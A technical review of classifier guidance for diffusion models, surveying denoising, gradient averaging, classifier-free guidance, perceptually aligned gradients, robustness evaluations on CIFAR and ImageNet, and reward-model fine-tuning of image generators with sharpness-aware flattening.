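In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained two small networks to recognize female faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained one on clean images and the other on noisy ones. They call the second network "robust", although it had no adversarial training. As noise was added, the clean-trained network's accuracy fell to chance before step 100 of 400, when a face still keeps about 88% of its contrast. Its gradient also changed much more between neighbouring steps than the other network's did. Guiding the diffusion model directly with this gradient pushed the images so far off course that the model produced no usable samples.

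### Removing the noise first

Another option is to remove the noise before classifying. Given its estimate ε̂ of the noise, a diffusion model can estimate the clean image in one step:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t.

This approximates the average E[x₀ | x_t], so it is blurry when there is a lot of noise.

*DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) adds a random amount of noise to each training photograph, denoises it in one step and trains the classifier to give the original label. A heavily noised photograph of a dog can come back looking like a building, which makes the label wrong. But such images also look poor, and the classifier learns to be less confident about them. A ResNet-50 trained this way classified 75.95% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.15% without the extra images. Adversarial training lowered the same architecture's accuracy far more.

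When Sastry and colleagues computed gradients through the denoising step, they found recognizable structure. Their explanation uses the derivative of the denoiser. Let x be the noisy image, m the clean image behind it (scaled as in the diffusion process), x̂ the denoiser's estimate of m, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For a perfect denoiser,

∂x̂/∂x = Cov[m | x] / σ².

The covariance matrix Cov[m | x] describes how the plausible clean images differ from one another. By the chain rule, the gradient at the noisy image is the gradient at the denoised image multiplied by the denoiser's derivative, which is proportional to this covariance. The multiplication strengthens changes that distinguish plausible images, such as the angle of a fox's head, relative to changes that don't, such as speckle.

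The two-coordinate classifier with weights (1, 3) shows the effect. In its data, the first coordinate is 2 or −2, equally often, and the second is always 0. If noise with σ = 1 has left the first coordinate at 0.5, the clean value could still be either 2 or −2. Its variance is about 1.7, while the second coordinate has none. Scaling the gradient (1, 3) by these variances gives (1.7, 0), which lies along the data. Denoising therefore gives the same direction as adversarial training without changing the weights.

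The theorem holds for any classifier, so by its account the alignment comes from the diffusion model. However, a real denoiser may not remove all the speckle. Augustin and colleagues also gave ordinary classifiers a denoised image, and the gradients still hardly changed the image.

Sastry and colleagues built a classifier that receives both the noisy image and its denoised version. Using it for guidance instead of a noise-trained classifier lowered the FID from 2.81 to 2.34 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.44 to 5.24 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, where precision and recall stayed the same. Better classification may explain part of the gain, since the new classifier was also more accurate on noisy ImageNet images, at 36.1% against 33.8%. Extra training may also have contributed, because the ImageNet version started from the noise-trained classifier and trained for another 50,000 steps.

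Vaeth and colleagues kept their ordinary classifier and simply gave it the denoised estimate. Its accuracy recovered, but its gradient still changed more from step to step than the noise-trained classifier's. They therefore replaced each gradient g with a running average,

v_new = 0.99 · v_old + 0.01 · g.

The average starts at zero and reaches only about a tenth of its full size after ten steps, so the earliest and least reliable gradients have little effect.

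A running average this slow will look stable regardless of its inputs, so the generated pictures are better evidence than the stability of the gradient. On CelebA, the FID against female faces alone was 13.9, better than the noise-trained classifier's. On an artificial dataset with three kinds of sports ball, the share of pictures classified as baseballs rose from 30% to 91%, and the FID against baseballs fell from 155.2 to 18.5.

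The shares come from the guiding classifier itself, so adversarial patterns would also raise them. The FID is less affected by this problem. The tasks were easy, though, with only two or three classes, and 58% of the CelebA photographs already belonged to the target class. The method also needs much more memory, because it computes gradients through the diffusion model as well as the classifier.

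### Averaging over altered copies

In training-free guidance, an existing network trained only on clean images guides a diffusion model through the denoised estimate. Shen and colleagues examined why this method sometimes fails.

The method is not an approximation to the exact formula. For a loss ℓ, the exact guidance term is the gradient of

log E[ exp(−ℓ(x₀)) | x_t ],

which averages over all the plausible clean images. Training-free guidance instead evaluates the loss once, at the average image. If half the plausible images show a fox on the left and half show one on the right, the average shows two faint foxes. The network's output for that blur needn't match its outputs for the separate pictures.

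Shen and colleagues therefore treat the method as optimization. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, each guidance step lowers the loss and the loss keeps falling once the diffusion steps become small. But a low loss does not guarantee a good picture. When they used an ordinary ResNet-50 to guide a model towards "indigo bird", the loss became low even in a run that failed to produce the bird.

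To fix this, they average the gradient over altered copies of the denoised image. Averaging over Gaussian noise would take an impractical number of copies in so many dimensions, so they use a handful of random shifts, resizings, colour changes and cut-outs. (Fort and Whitaker used random shifts and noise in a similar way, without a diffusion model.) They also adapt the size of each guidance step to the size of the gradient.

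In one test, a CLIP model guided an ImageNet diffusion model towards text prompts, and a larger CLIP model scored how well the pictures matched the text. The new method scored 27.7, and four earlier training-free methods scored between 24.3 and 25.9. Scoring with a different model makes it harder for adversarial pictures to do well, but adversarial changes often transfer between networks, and these two are closely related. The test also combined the averaging with the new step size, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. Shen and colleagues say that adversarial gradients can't be fully eliminated without training.

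### Starting with several classes

Dinh, Liu and Xu (2023), in *Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance*, leave the classifier alone and change the target. They replace the gradient for one class with a weighted sum,

Σ_i s_i ∇ log p(y_i | x_t),

where the weights s_i add up to 1. Ordinary guidance gives the chosen class all the weight. Dinh and colleagues argue that this suppresses features the class shares with others. For instance, guidance towards "Brittany spaniel" tended to produce a dog's face seen from the front, with little of the variety in pose and background that photographs of spaniels have.

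In progressive guidance, the starting weights depend on how similar the classes' text descriptions are. For a leopard, the weights start at 0.0022 for "leopard" and 0.0016 for "tiger", with the rest spread over the other classes. The weight for "leopard" reaches 0.36 halfway through and 0.99 at the end.

Part of the effect could come from weaker guidance at the start. If the weights equal the classifier's own probabilities, the weighted gradients cancel exactly, and on a very noisy image both the weights and the probabilities tend to be spread across classes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because equal starting weights with the same schedule gave an FID of 16.39 on 64 × 64 ImageNet images, compared with 6.40 for ordinary guidance and 5.16 for progressive guidance.

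Dinh and colleagues measured adversarial effects by classifying the generated pictures with other networks that weren't used for guidance. They first adjusted the guidance scales to give nearly equal FIDs. On 256 × 256 pictures, the other networks recognized the intended class 79.65% of the time with ordinary guidance and 85.04% with progressive guidance. This test is useful because a pattern that exploits one network should fool several others less often. However, in a nearly identical comparison, precision rose from 0.81 to 0.85 and recall fell from 0.52 to 0.49, so some of the improvement may come from more typical pictures. The lower recall also means that the method didn't preserve variety at this resolution, although recall rose slightly on the smaller pictures.

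### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the separate classifier. They disliked training an extra network on noisy images, and they also raised the suspicion that classifier guidance amounts to an attack on the Inception network.

Their method trains one diffusion model on labelled images but randomly leaves out some of the labels. The model can then estimate two data scores, one for images of class y and one for all images. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two is the gradient of an implicit classifier. Each step follows

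∇ log p(x_t | y) + w ( ∇ log p(x_t | y) − ∇ log p(x_t) ),

where w sets the strength of the guidance.

If both estimates are exact, the part in brackets equals the gradient of a perfect noise-trained classifier. But in practice, a classifier can lower its loss with any pattern that predicts the label, while a diffusion model has to predict the image itself. Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two learned data scores is generally not the exact gradient of any classifier. Following that difference is therefore not a gradient-based attack on a classifier.

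For class labels, classifier-free guidance needs no second network but runs the diffusion model twice at every step. In tests by Dinh and colleagues, it took 487 GPU hours to generate 50,000 pictures, compared with 341 for classifier guidance. The other networks recognized the intended class in 87.14% of the classifier-free pictures and 86.60% of those made with progressive guidance combined with another improvement. The two methods had similar FIDs.

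The case for classifier-free guidance is stronger when images are generated from text, because a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, while captions are open-ended and hard to predict from an image. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) trained a 3.5-billion-parameter diffusion model on captioned images and compared classifier-free guidance with CLIP guidance. They noted that classifier-free guidance can use the diffusion model's own knowledge instead of relying on a separate, sometimes smaller, network. Human raters preferred the images made with classifier-free guidance, both for realism and for how well they matched the caption.

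The raters' preference conflicted with a CLIP-based measure of how well pictures match captions. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples for the CLIP model that computed the measure. The CLIP model they used for guidance had been trained on noisy images, so if they were right, that training didn't prevent the problem.

### Where a separate scorer is still needed

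A diffusion model can use classifier-free guidance only for the kinds of condition it saw in training. A separate scorer can add new kinds after training, such as a sketch, a layout or a particular person's face. Shen and colleagues report that in molecule design and some reinforcement learning, where examples paired with the desired condition are scarce, training-free guidance outperforms methods that need extra training.

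A separate scorer is also unavoidable when the purpose is to explain that scorer. *DocVCE* (2025) makes counterfactual images for classifiers of scanned documents. In its preliminary experiments, direct classifier guidance generally produced adversarial examples. The method therefore compares the classifier's gradient with that of the diffusion model's implicit classifier, patch by patch, and sets the classifier's gradient to zero wherever the angle between the two is too large. Farid and colleagues proposed this filter, which removes speckle but can also hide a classifier's actual reliance on speckle.

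### Comparisons with adversarial training

Most of these methods either smooth the classifier's gradient, for example by averaging over altered copies of the input, or move the input closer to real images, for example by denoising it. Flattening a reward model is another kind of smoothing. None of these methods searches for the worst small change to the input, so steep slopes can remain in directions that random changes rarely take. Whether these slopes matter for guidance has to be tested, and few experiments include an adversarially trained classifier.

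Shen and colleagues compared pictures made by four classifiers without a diffusion model. They started from a random background and took 1000 gradient steps towards "cock" or "goldfinch". The noise-trained classifier's pictures resembled the birds, as one would expect from the adversarially trained classifier shown beside it. An ordinary ResNet-50's pictures did not, but averaging its gradient over ten altered copies of the picture brought out the birds' colour and shape. The comparison covers only two classes and has no ratings, so it can't establish which gradients are better for guidance.

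Sastry and colleagues give the only numerical comparison, on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels.

| Guidance classifier | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 5.46 | 194.48 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Adversarially trained | 5.44 | 142.61 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Given noisy and denoised images | 5.24 | 201.72 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The classifier with denoised images has the best FID and Inception Score, but the adversarially trained classifier has the best recall. Weaker guidance would also produce the lower precision and higher recall seen with the adversarially trained classifier. Sastry and colleagues used a guidance scale of 2.5 on ImageNet, following Dhariwal and Nichol's settings for an ordinary classifier, and a larger scale might have suited the adversarially trained one better. They also had to adapt that classifier from Kawar and colleagues' published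 version, which had not been tested at this resolution. A fairer comparison would tune the scale for each classifier and then compare recall at equal precision.

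## Does a recognizable gradient mean the scorer withstands stronger optimization?

Robust training tends to make a classifier's gradients recognizable. If recognizable gradients also implied robustness, choosing a scorer for guidance would be easy. One could follow the scorer's gradient for a while and look at the resulting picture. A good picture would mean that stronger optimization wouldn't find high-scoring noise either.

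### Training the gradients directly

Testing the reverse takes a classifier whose gradients are aligned for some reason other than robust training. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, built such classifiers by adding a second term to the usual loss:

−log p(y|x) + λ Σ_k [ 1 − cos(∇f_k(x), g_k(x)) ].

Here f_k is the logit for class k, and g_k(x) is a target gradient, the direction in which the image x should change to look more like class k. The function cos is the cosine of the angle between its two arguments, so the second term is zero when every logit's gradient points in the same direction as its target, whatever its length. The network trains only on unattacked images.

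The two-coordinate linear classifier shows why the gradient's direction alone could affect robustness. With weights (1, 3), every example has a margin of 2, and an attacker needs a change of length 2/√10 ≈ 0.63 to reverse the answer. With weights (1, 0), the margin is still 2, but the attacker needs a change of length 2. Making all the weights ten times larger changes neither length, because the margin and the slope grow together. A deep network is more complicated because its gradient varies from input to input and the new loss constrains it only at the training images.

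Nobody knows the correct target gradients, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes:

- the direction from x to one arbitrary training image of class k
- the direction from x to the average training image of class k
- the direction from x to the nearest image in a limited sample of class k
- a diffusion model's data score for class k minus its data score for all images

The last of these is the gradient of the implicit classifier behind classifier-free guidance. Ganz and colleagues computed it at medium noise levels because with more noise, the target has little to do with the original image, and with less, the conditional and unconditional scores are almost equal, so their difference means little.

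They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean images | L2 attack, size 0.5 | L∞ attack, size 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned to class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned to nearest images | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
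| Aligned to diffusion scores | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Every version of the alignment loss made the network much more robust, and raising λ made both the gradients more recognizable and the network more robust. When the network was a vision transformer instead, alignment to diffusion scores even outperformed L2 adversarial training, with 61.0% accuracy against 43.0% under L2 attacks. It also did better on a dataset with only 5000 training images, at 66.0% against 46.0%.

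It is less clear that the robustness comes from the gradients being perceptual. Pointing every "frog" gradient at one arbitrary frog picture worked about as well as pointing it at the average frog, although a single picture shows little of what frogs have in common. All these directions change smoothly from one image to the next, so a network that matches them needs fairly smooth gradients too, and that smoothness might explain the robustness instead. Training the gradients to point towards a fixed picture of noise would help separate the two explanations, because those directions would change just as smoothly but have no perceptual meaning.

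An older paper with a similar aim, *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2020), trained a network's input gradients to resemble natural images, but RobustBench lists that network's accuracy under L∞ attacks as only 0.26%. Training for recognizable gradients can therefore make a classifier robust but doesn't guarantee it.

### An ensemble with recognizable gradients

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, worked from the hypothesis that a model is robust if attacks on it usually produce changes that people can interpret. Their classifier has three parts:

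1. The network receives each picture at several resolutions at once (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across for CIFAR-10), with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour.
2. Small classifiers attached to the intermediate layers each predict the label. An attack that makes the last layer classify a dog as a car often leaves the intermediate layers still classifying it as a dog.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest value across the layers. For each class it returns one of the higher remaining values, the third highest in the public code.

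Gradient ascent on this classifier produced recognizable pictures of the target classes. Without any adversarial training, the classifier reached about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Light adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench was still at 42.66%.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier from its public code and attacked it on 100 test images with progressively stronger methods. The table shows how accuracy fell as they added each improvement to the previous ones.

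| Attack (L∞, size 8/255) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random noise and shifts | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The classifier was the same throughout, so only the quality of the search changed. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still gets right after an attack. It is an upper bound on the classifier's true robustness, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists within the radius. Researchers call this gradient masking when the attack fails because the gradient doesn't lead to the example.

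An invisible change raises the score of the linear scorer with 150,528 inputs by 5.9. As an extreme example, suppose someone rounds that score down to the nearest tenth. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow and the scorer appears perfectly robust. But the invisible change still raises the score by about 5.9, and an attacker can compute it on the unrounded scorer and apply it to the rounded one.

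CrossMax has a milder effect of this kind. For each class, the output depends mainly on whichever layer has the third-highest value, and a small step can change which layer that is. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, since it keeps changing what an attacker has to optimize against. Averaging the layers gives the attacker a steadier direction. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial images made this way also fooled the original classifier, so CrossMax had been making existing adversarial examples harder to find. The random noise did this too, by making the loss surface so spiky that a single gradient was a poor guide.

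They separately tested the original attack by retraining the classifier's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack passed only 60% of these tests.

The pictures were probably recognizable despite the misleading gradients because the search that produced them traveled a long way. Zhang and colleagues found that the spikes in the loss were small and local, while its shape at a larger scale was more stable. A long search probably follows the larger shape, which depends on coarse features because the network receives heavily blurred copies of the picture. A search confined to 8/255 stays among the spikes, so the recognizable pictures gave no information about how it would perform.

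A masked scorer can look safe with one optimizer and fail with another. Someone improving a guidance method might reasonably take more steps, average gradients or use a smoother copy of the scorer, and here those changes exposed the adversarial examples.

### A disputed measurement

The first version of the re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and applied the 8/255 limit to each round separately, so the total change from the original image could reach 160/255, more than half the brightness range. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the figures above come from their corrected version.

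Fort also attacked a stronger version of the classifier, which combines all 54 layers of its network, and obtained a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. That is higher than 13.8% but less than half of the 48% that he and Lakshminarayanan had reported. Zhang and colleagues could not test the largest models or those with added adversarial training, because neither the models nor their training code was public.

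Some of the successful attacks also seemed to change what people saw. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures with a short list of classes, and most people chose the same wrong class as the model, such as "road" for a house. This is weak evidence, but it agrees with a small human study. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that people's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures would level off near 90%, because some changes within 8/255 produce pictures that no longer match their original labels. Perfect robust accuracy is therefore the wrong goal on this test, though such pictures explain only about ten percentage points of a model's shortfall from it.

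### The best robust accuracies

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 was 73.71%, under L∞ changes of up to 8/255. The network comes from the same paper by Bartoldson and colleagues, classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. A network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the same list. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robustness will rise slowly with scale and level off at about 90%, but they consider it impractical to improve much on their own result by scaling alone.

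On ImageNet, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack in mid-2024 was 59.64%, for pixel changes of up to 4/255. Standard attacks can overstate a classifier's robustness. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy, measured with AutoAttack, was 71.28%, but this fell to 64.20% when the evaluators added adversarial images computed on the network from which it was built.

The best CIFAR-10 network still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images after changes that people mostly wouldn't notice. These changes all fall within the threat model it was trained for.

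### Larger changes and other norms

Ganz and colleagues measured what happens outside the threat model, again with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10.

| Training | L2, size 0.5 | L2, size 1 | L∞, size 8/255 | L∞, size 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, L2 size 0.5 | 60.8% | 18.8% | 19.6% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial, L∞ size 8/255 | 56.6% | 25.3% | 37.6% | 8.0% |
| Aligned to diffusion scores | 55.4% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 1.9% |

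Doubling the attack radius cuts the L2-trained network's accuracy by more than two thirds. Changing the norm does almost as much damage, because neither threat model contains the other. An L2 limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by half the brightness range, which an L∞ limit of 8/255 forbids. The L∞ limit lets the attacker change all 3072 values by 8/255 at once, and that change has an L2 length of

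8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74.

The network with aligned gradients loses less accuracy than the others when the L2 radius doubles, perhaps because its training isn't tied to one radius. It has no such advantage under L∞ attacks.

Training at a larger radius would extend the protection, but too large a radius would make the network insensitive to the label as well. Generating an image from noise takes far larger changes than any in the table.

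### Searching from pure noise

Salvatore and colleagues examined how networks classify pictures at such distances by sampling perceptual manifolds, the sets of pictures that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They started each search from a picture of random pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then followed the gradient of the class's log-probability, keeping every value within that range, until the network's confidence passed 90%.

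There was no prior and no limit on the distance, so the result depended on the scorer and the starting noise. The researchers then measured in how many directions the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal directions, the participation ratio is

(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i².

This gives 3 for samples that vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, and a value close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance.

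| Pictures | Participation ratio, out of 3072 |
|---|---|
| Accepted by a standard network | about 3060 |
| Accepted by a network with 43% robust accuracy | 1397 to 3016, depending on the class |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 on average |
| Real photographs of one class | about 10 |

The ratio fell as robustness increased across the 18 CIFAR-10 networks. It is an effective dimension rather than a strict one, because a classifier's output is continuous and any picture well inside the accepted set therefore has accepted neighbours in all 3072 directions.

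The figure for the standard network also reflects the starting pictures more than the class. A million pictures of random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3063, and the search had to change the starting pictures so little that the results varied almost exactly as the noise did. This is a serious flaw in the network, because practically any noise picture is close to one that it confidently classifies as a cat.

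Samples from the network with 43% robust accuracy still looked like noise in every class. One network with 60% robust accuracy produced recognizable dogs and horses, and one with 71% produced recognizable dogs, horses and deer. These classes had the lowest participation ratios, between 80 and about 310. Both networks' samples from other classes remained unrecognizable.

Santurkar and colleagues had produced better pictures from robust classifiers, but their search started from a blurry picture of the class and ran for a fixed 60 steps, whereas this one started from white noise and stopped as soon as the network was 90% confident. Much of the noise in the samples may be left over from the start. But robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to real photographs that they classify correctly, so the noisy samples scored higher than real photographs do, and an optimizer that only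 needs a high score could stop there.

Robustness made the search travel further, and it hardly moved for the least robust networks. For the networks with the lowest participation ratios, the squared distance from the starting noise was about 600, an L2 distance of about 24. An L∞ attack of 8/255 can move an input an L2 distance of at most 1.74, so standard robustness tests cover about the first 7% of the distance the search travelled.

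The nearest accepted picture could be less than 24 away, because gradient ascent doesn't necessarily take the shortest route. Still, two random noise pictures are typically √(3072/6) ≈ 22.6 apart, so the search changed the starting picture about as much as replacing it with another noise picture would have. Searches that started from real photographs of other classes covered slightly shorter distances, and the networks that required greater distances from noise generally required greater distances from photographs too.

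Salvatore and colleagues explain the link between distance and dimension with a toy model that treats the accepted set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional space. The part of a random point's squared distance perpendicular to the ellipsoid averages (D − d)/6, or 1/6 for each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Real perceptual manifolds aren't ellipsoids, and the evidence from the 18 networks is correlational, so it remains open whether training a network to accept a lower-dimensional set would make it robust.

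The choice of networks also limits the result. The researchers left out networks with masked gradients because sampling from them would have taken too much computation. The search also failed for "dog" in one of the more robust networks and for "horse" in another. Those networks might have very few noise-like pictures in these classes, or the search might have been too weak to find them.

The pattern also held on ImageNet, with a threshold of 80% confidence. A standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class. More robust networks had lower ratios, and some of their samples showed textures and parts of objects. CLIP did no better than the standard classifier. The researchers searched for pictures with a similarity of at least 0.6 to a description, about twice the similarity between a real photograph and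 a simple caption. The results looked like noise, and a string of random letters had as large an accepted set as "a photo of a bedroom".

### Penalizing confidence in the wrong pictures

Adversarial training asks for the correct label near training images and makes no demand elsewhere. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, added such a demand. Their method, RATIO, also trains on pictures outside the dataset's classes and penalizes the network for being confident about them. The loss is

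E_in[ max L(y, x + δ) ] + λ E_out[ max L(uniform, x + δ) ].

The first average is over labelled training images, and its inner maximum is the usual attack. The second is over outside images, for which the target is an equal probability for every class. There the attack looks for the small change to each image that most raises the loss, which pushes the network's prediction away from uniform. For CIFAR-10, the outside images came from a collection of 80 million small web images, and the attack could change each one by an L2 distance of up to 1.

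To test the result, the researchers measured how well a network's confidence separates CIFAR-10 images from images in other datasets. A separation of 100% means every CIFAR-10 image gets more confidence than every outside image, and 50% is no better than chance. For the last column, an attacker first changed the outside images by up to 1 to raise the network's confidence in them.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L2, size 0.5 | L2, size 1 | L∞, size 8/255 | Separation | Separation under attack |
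|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Joint classifier and density | 92.8% | 40.5% | 6.8% | 7.2% | 75.0% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial, L2 size 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 38.2% | 30.6% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
| RATIO, L2 size 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 44.1% | 37.7% | 95.6% | 83.6% |

Ordinary adversarial training left the network's separation close to chance under attack, so its robustness near real CIFAR-10 images evidently didn't extend to other images. The joint model of Grathwohl and colleagues did even worse, although they had reported that it does not confidently classify nonsensical images. RATIO raised the separation to 83.6% and also improved robustness on CIFAR-10 images, including against attacks outside the training threat model.

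When the researchers used the networks to alter pictures, adversarial training and RATIO produced similar class features on CIFAR-10. But when the starting picture came from outside the training distribution, the adversarially trained network could become very confident before any strong feature of the class had appeared, while a RATIO network's confidence tended to rise only once such features were visible. The researchers judged this by eye. If an optimizer is going to stop at a high score, it needs a scorer whose confidence rises only when the features are there.

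RATIO's benefit depends on the choice of outside pictures. It improved robustness less on photographs of house numbers, which the researchers attributed to the web images looking nothing like house numbers. White noise also looks nothing like web images, and a search that starts there may travel more than twenty times the radius within which RATIO penalizes confidence. None of the 18 networks that Salvatore and colleagues sampled was trained with RATIO, so their results don't show whether such a network's high-confidence pictures would look less like noise.

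## Do the findings carry over from classifiers to reward models?

A reward model for images takes a text prompt and a picture and returns a number that estimates how much people would like that picture for that prompt. It learns this from human judgements of pictures. HPSv2 and PickScore, two widely used examples, are fine-tuned CLIP models. ImageReward builds on BLIP, a different image-text network.

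### Fine-tuning a generator on a reward

Classifier guidance steers one picture at a time and leaves the diffusion model's weights alone. A scorer can also be used to change the weights, so that the model makes higher-scoring pictures without any guidance. If x₀(θ) is the picture that a model with weights θ generates from some noise and a prompt, and r is the reward, the chain rule gives

∇_θ r(x₀(θ)) = (∂x₀/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_x r(x₀).

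The factor ∇_x r is the reward's input gradient. The other factor converts the desired pixel changes into weight changes. Each training step generates some pictures, computes the reward's gradient with respect to the weights, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the reward.

Passing the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so the usual methods shorten the path. The most common form of DRaFT passes it back through only the last step, and AlignProp through a random number of final steps. ReFL estimates the clean picture directly from a partly denoised one. DRTune makes a similar estimate but computes gradients at a tenth of the steps, spread over the whole process.

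All these methods are prone to reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure doesn't. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a gap between the true objective and the learned reward. Strong optimization moves the generator towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the learned reward is least reliable. Nobody can compute the true objective, so researchers usually infer reward hacking when the optimized reward rises while other reward models' scores fall and the pictures look worse.

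In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, for example, Kim and Sim (2026) used DRaFT to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, on HPSv2. On a standard set of test prompts, HPSv2 rose from 24.02 to 25.59, while PickScore fell from 21.02 to 20.96. ImageReward rose slightly, so the numerical evidence of hacking is weak in this case.

### Flattening the reward

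Kim and Sim compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack. Both follow a network's input gradient, and both can raise a score steeply through changes that don't improve the picture. The experiments of Kawar and colleagues suggest using a robust scorer instead. But Kim and Sim consider it impractical to make a preference model that robust, because adversarial training requires a more expressive network and a lot of labelled data. They leave the reward model as it is and replace its output with the lowest reward nearby:

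r_flat(x) = min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of r(x + δ).

Suppose a picture scores 5 and a tiny change raises its score to 8, but some pictures within radius ρ of the changed one still score 5. The flattened reward for the changed picture is then at most 5, so the change brings no gain in fine-tuning. If a different change gives a score of 8 throughout the radius, the flattened reward is 8 and the improvement still counts.

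Finding the exact minimum would require a search at every training step. Kim and Sim take a single step against the gradient instead:

r_flat(x) ≈ r( x − ρ ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖ ).

In practice, this means computing the reward's gradient at a slightly worse picture than the one the model generated.

For a linear scorer with weights w, the flattened reward is r(x) − ρ‖w‖. The subtracted term is the same for every picture, so the gradient is still w, including its speckle, whereas adversarial training would change w itself. Flattening can only help where the gradient changes within the radius, and the radius that worked best was 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that amounts to about 1/350 of a brightness level per value in a 512 × 512 picture, so the reward's gradient would have to change over extremely short distances for flattening to matter.

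The second part of the method does the same to the generator's weights. It moves them a small distance in the direction that lowers the reward,

ε = −ρ_w ∇_θ r / ‖∇_θ r‖,

and generates the picture with θ + ε. This borrows from sharpness-aware minimization, a training technique that looks for weights whose neighbours also perform well. Here the nearby pictures are ones that a slightly different generator would make, so they needn't include arbitrary speckle. The full method computes the gradient of r(x₀(θ + ε) + δ) and uses it to update the original weights θ.

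To support the idea, Kim and Sim measured the reward's sharpness, the average difference between r(x) and r_flat(x), while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, both used as proxies for human preference. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be correlated. Sharpness over a small radius also mostly measures how steep the reward is, and a linear reward can be very steep even though flattening wouldn't change its gradient.

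The table gives the results on the same test prompts. Every version was fine-tuned on HPSv2 alone.

| Fine-tuning method | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| DRaFT, flattened | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 | 21.57 | 0.536 |
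| ReFL, flattened | 31.67 | 21.70 | 0.671 |
| DRTune | 30.63 | 21.34 | 0.477 |
| DRTune, flattened | 31.16 | 21.52 | 0.540 |

Without flattening, DRaFT and AlignProp lowered PickScore below the original model's score, and flattening raised it above that level. But flattening also raised HPSv2, the reward being optimized, in every case. If flattening only prevented the generator from exploiting HPSv2, we would expect HPSv2 to rise less than it did without flattening. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from better optimization, especially for AlignProp, whose HPSv2 score rose by 4.47.

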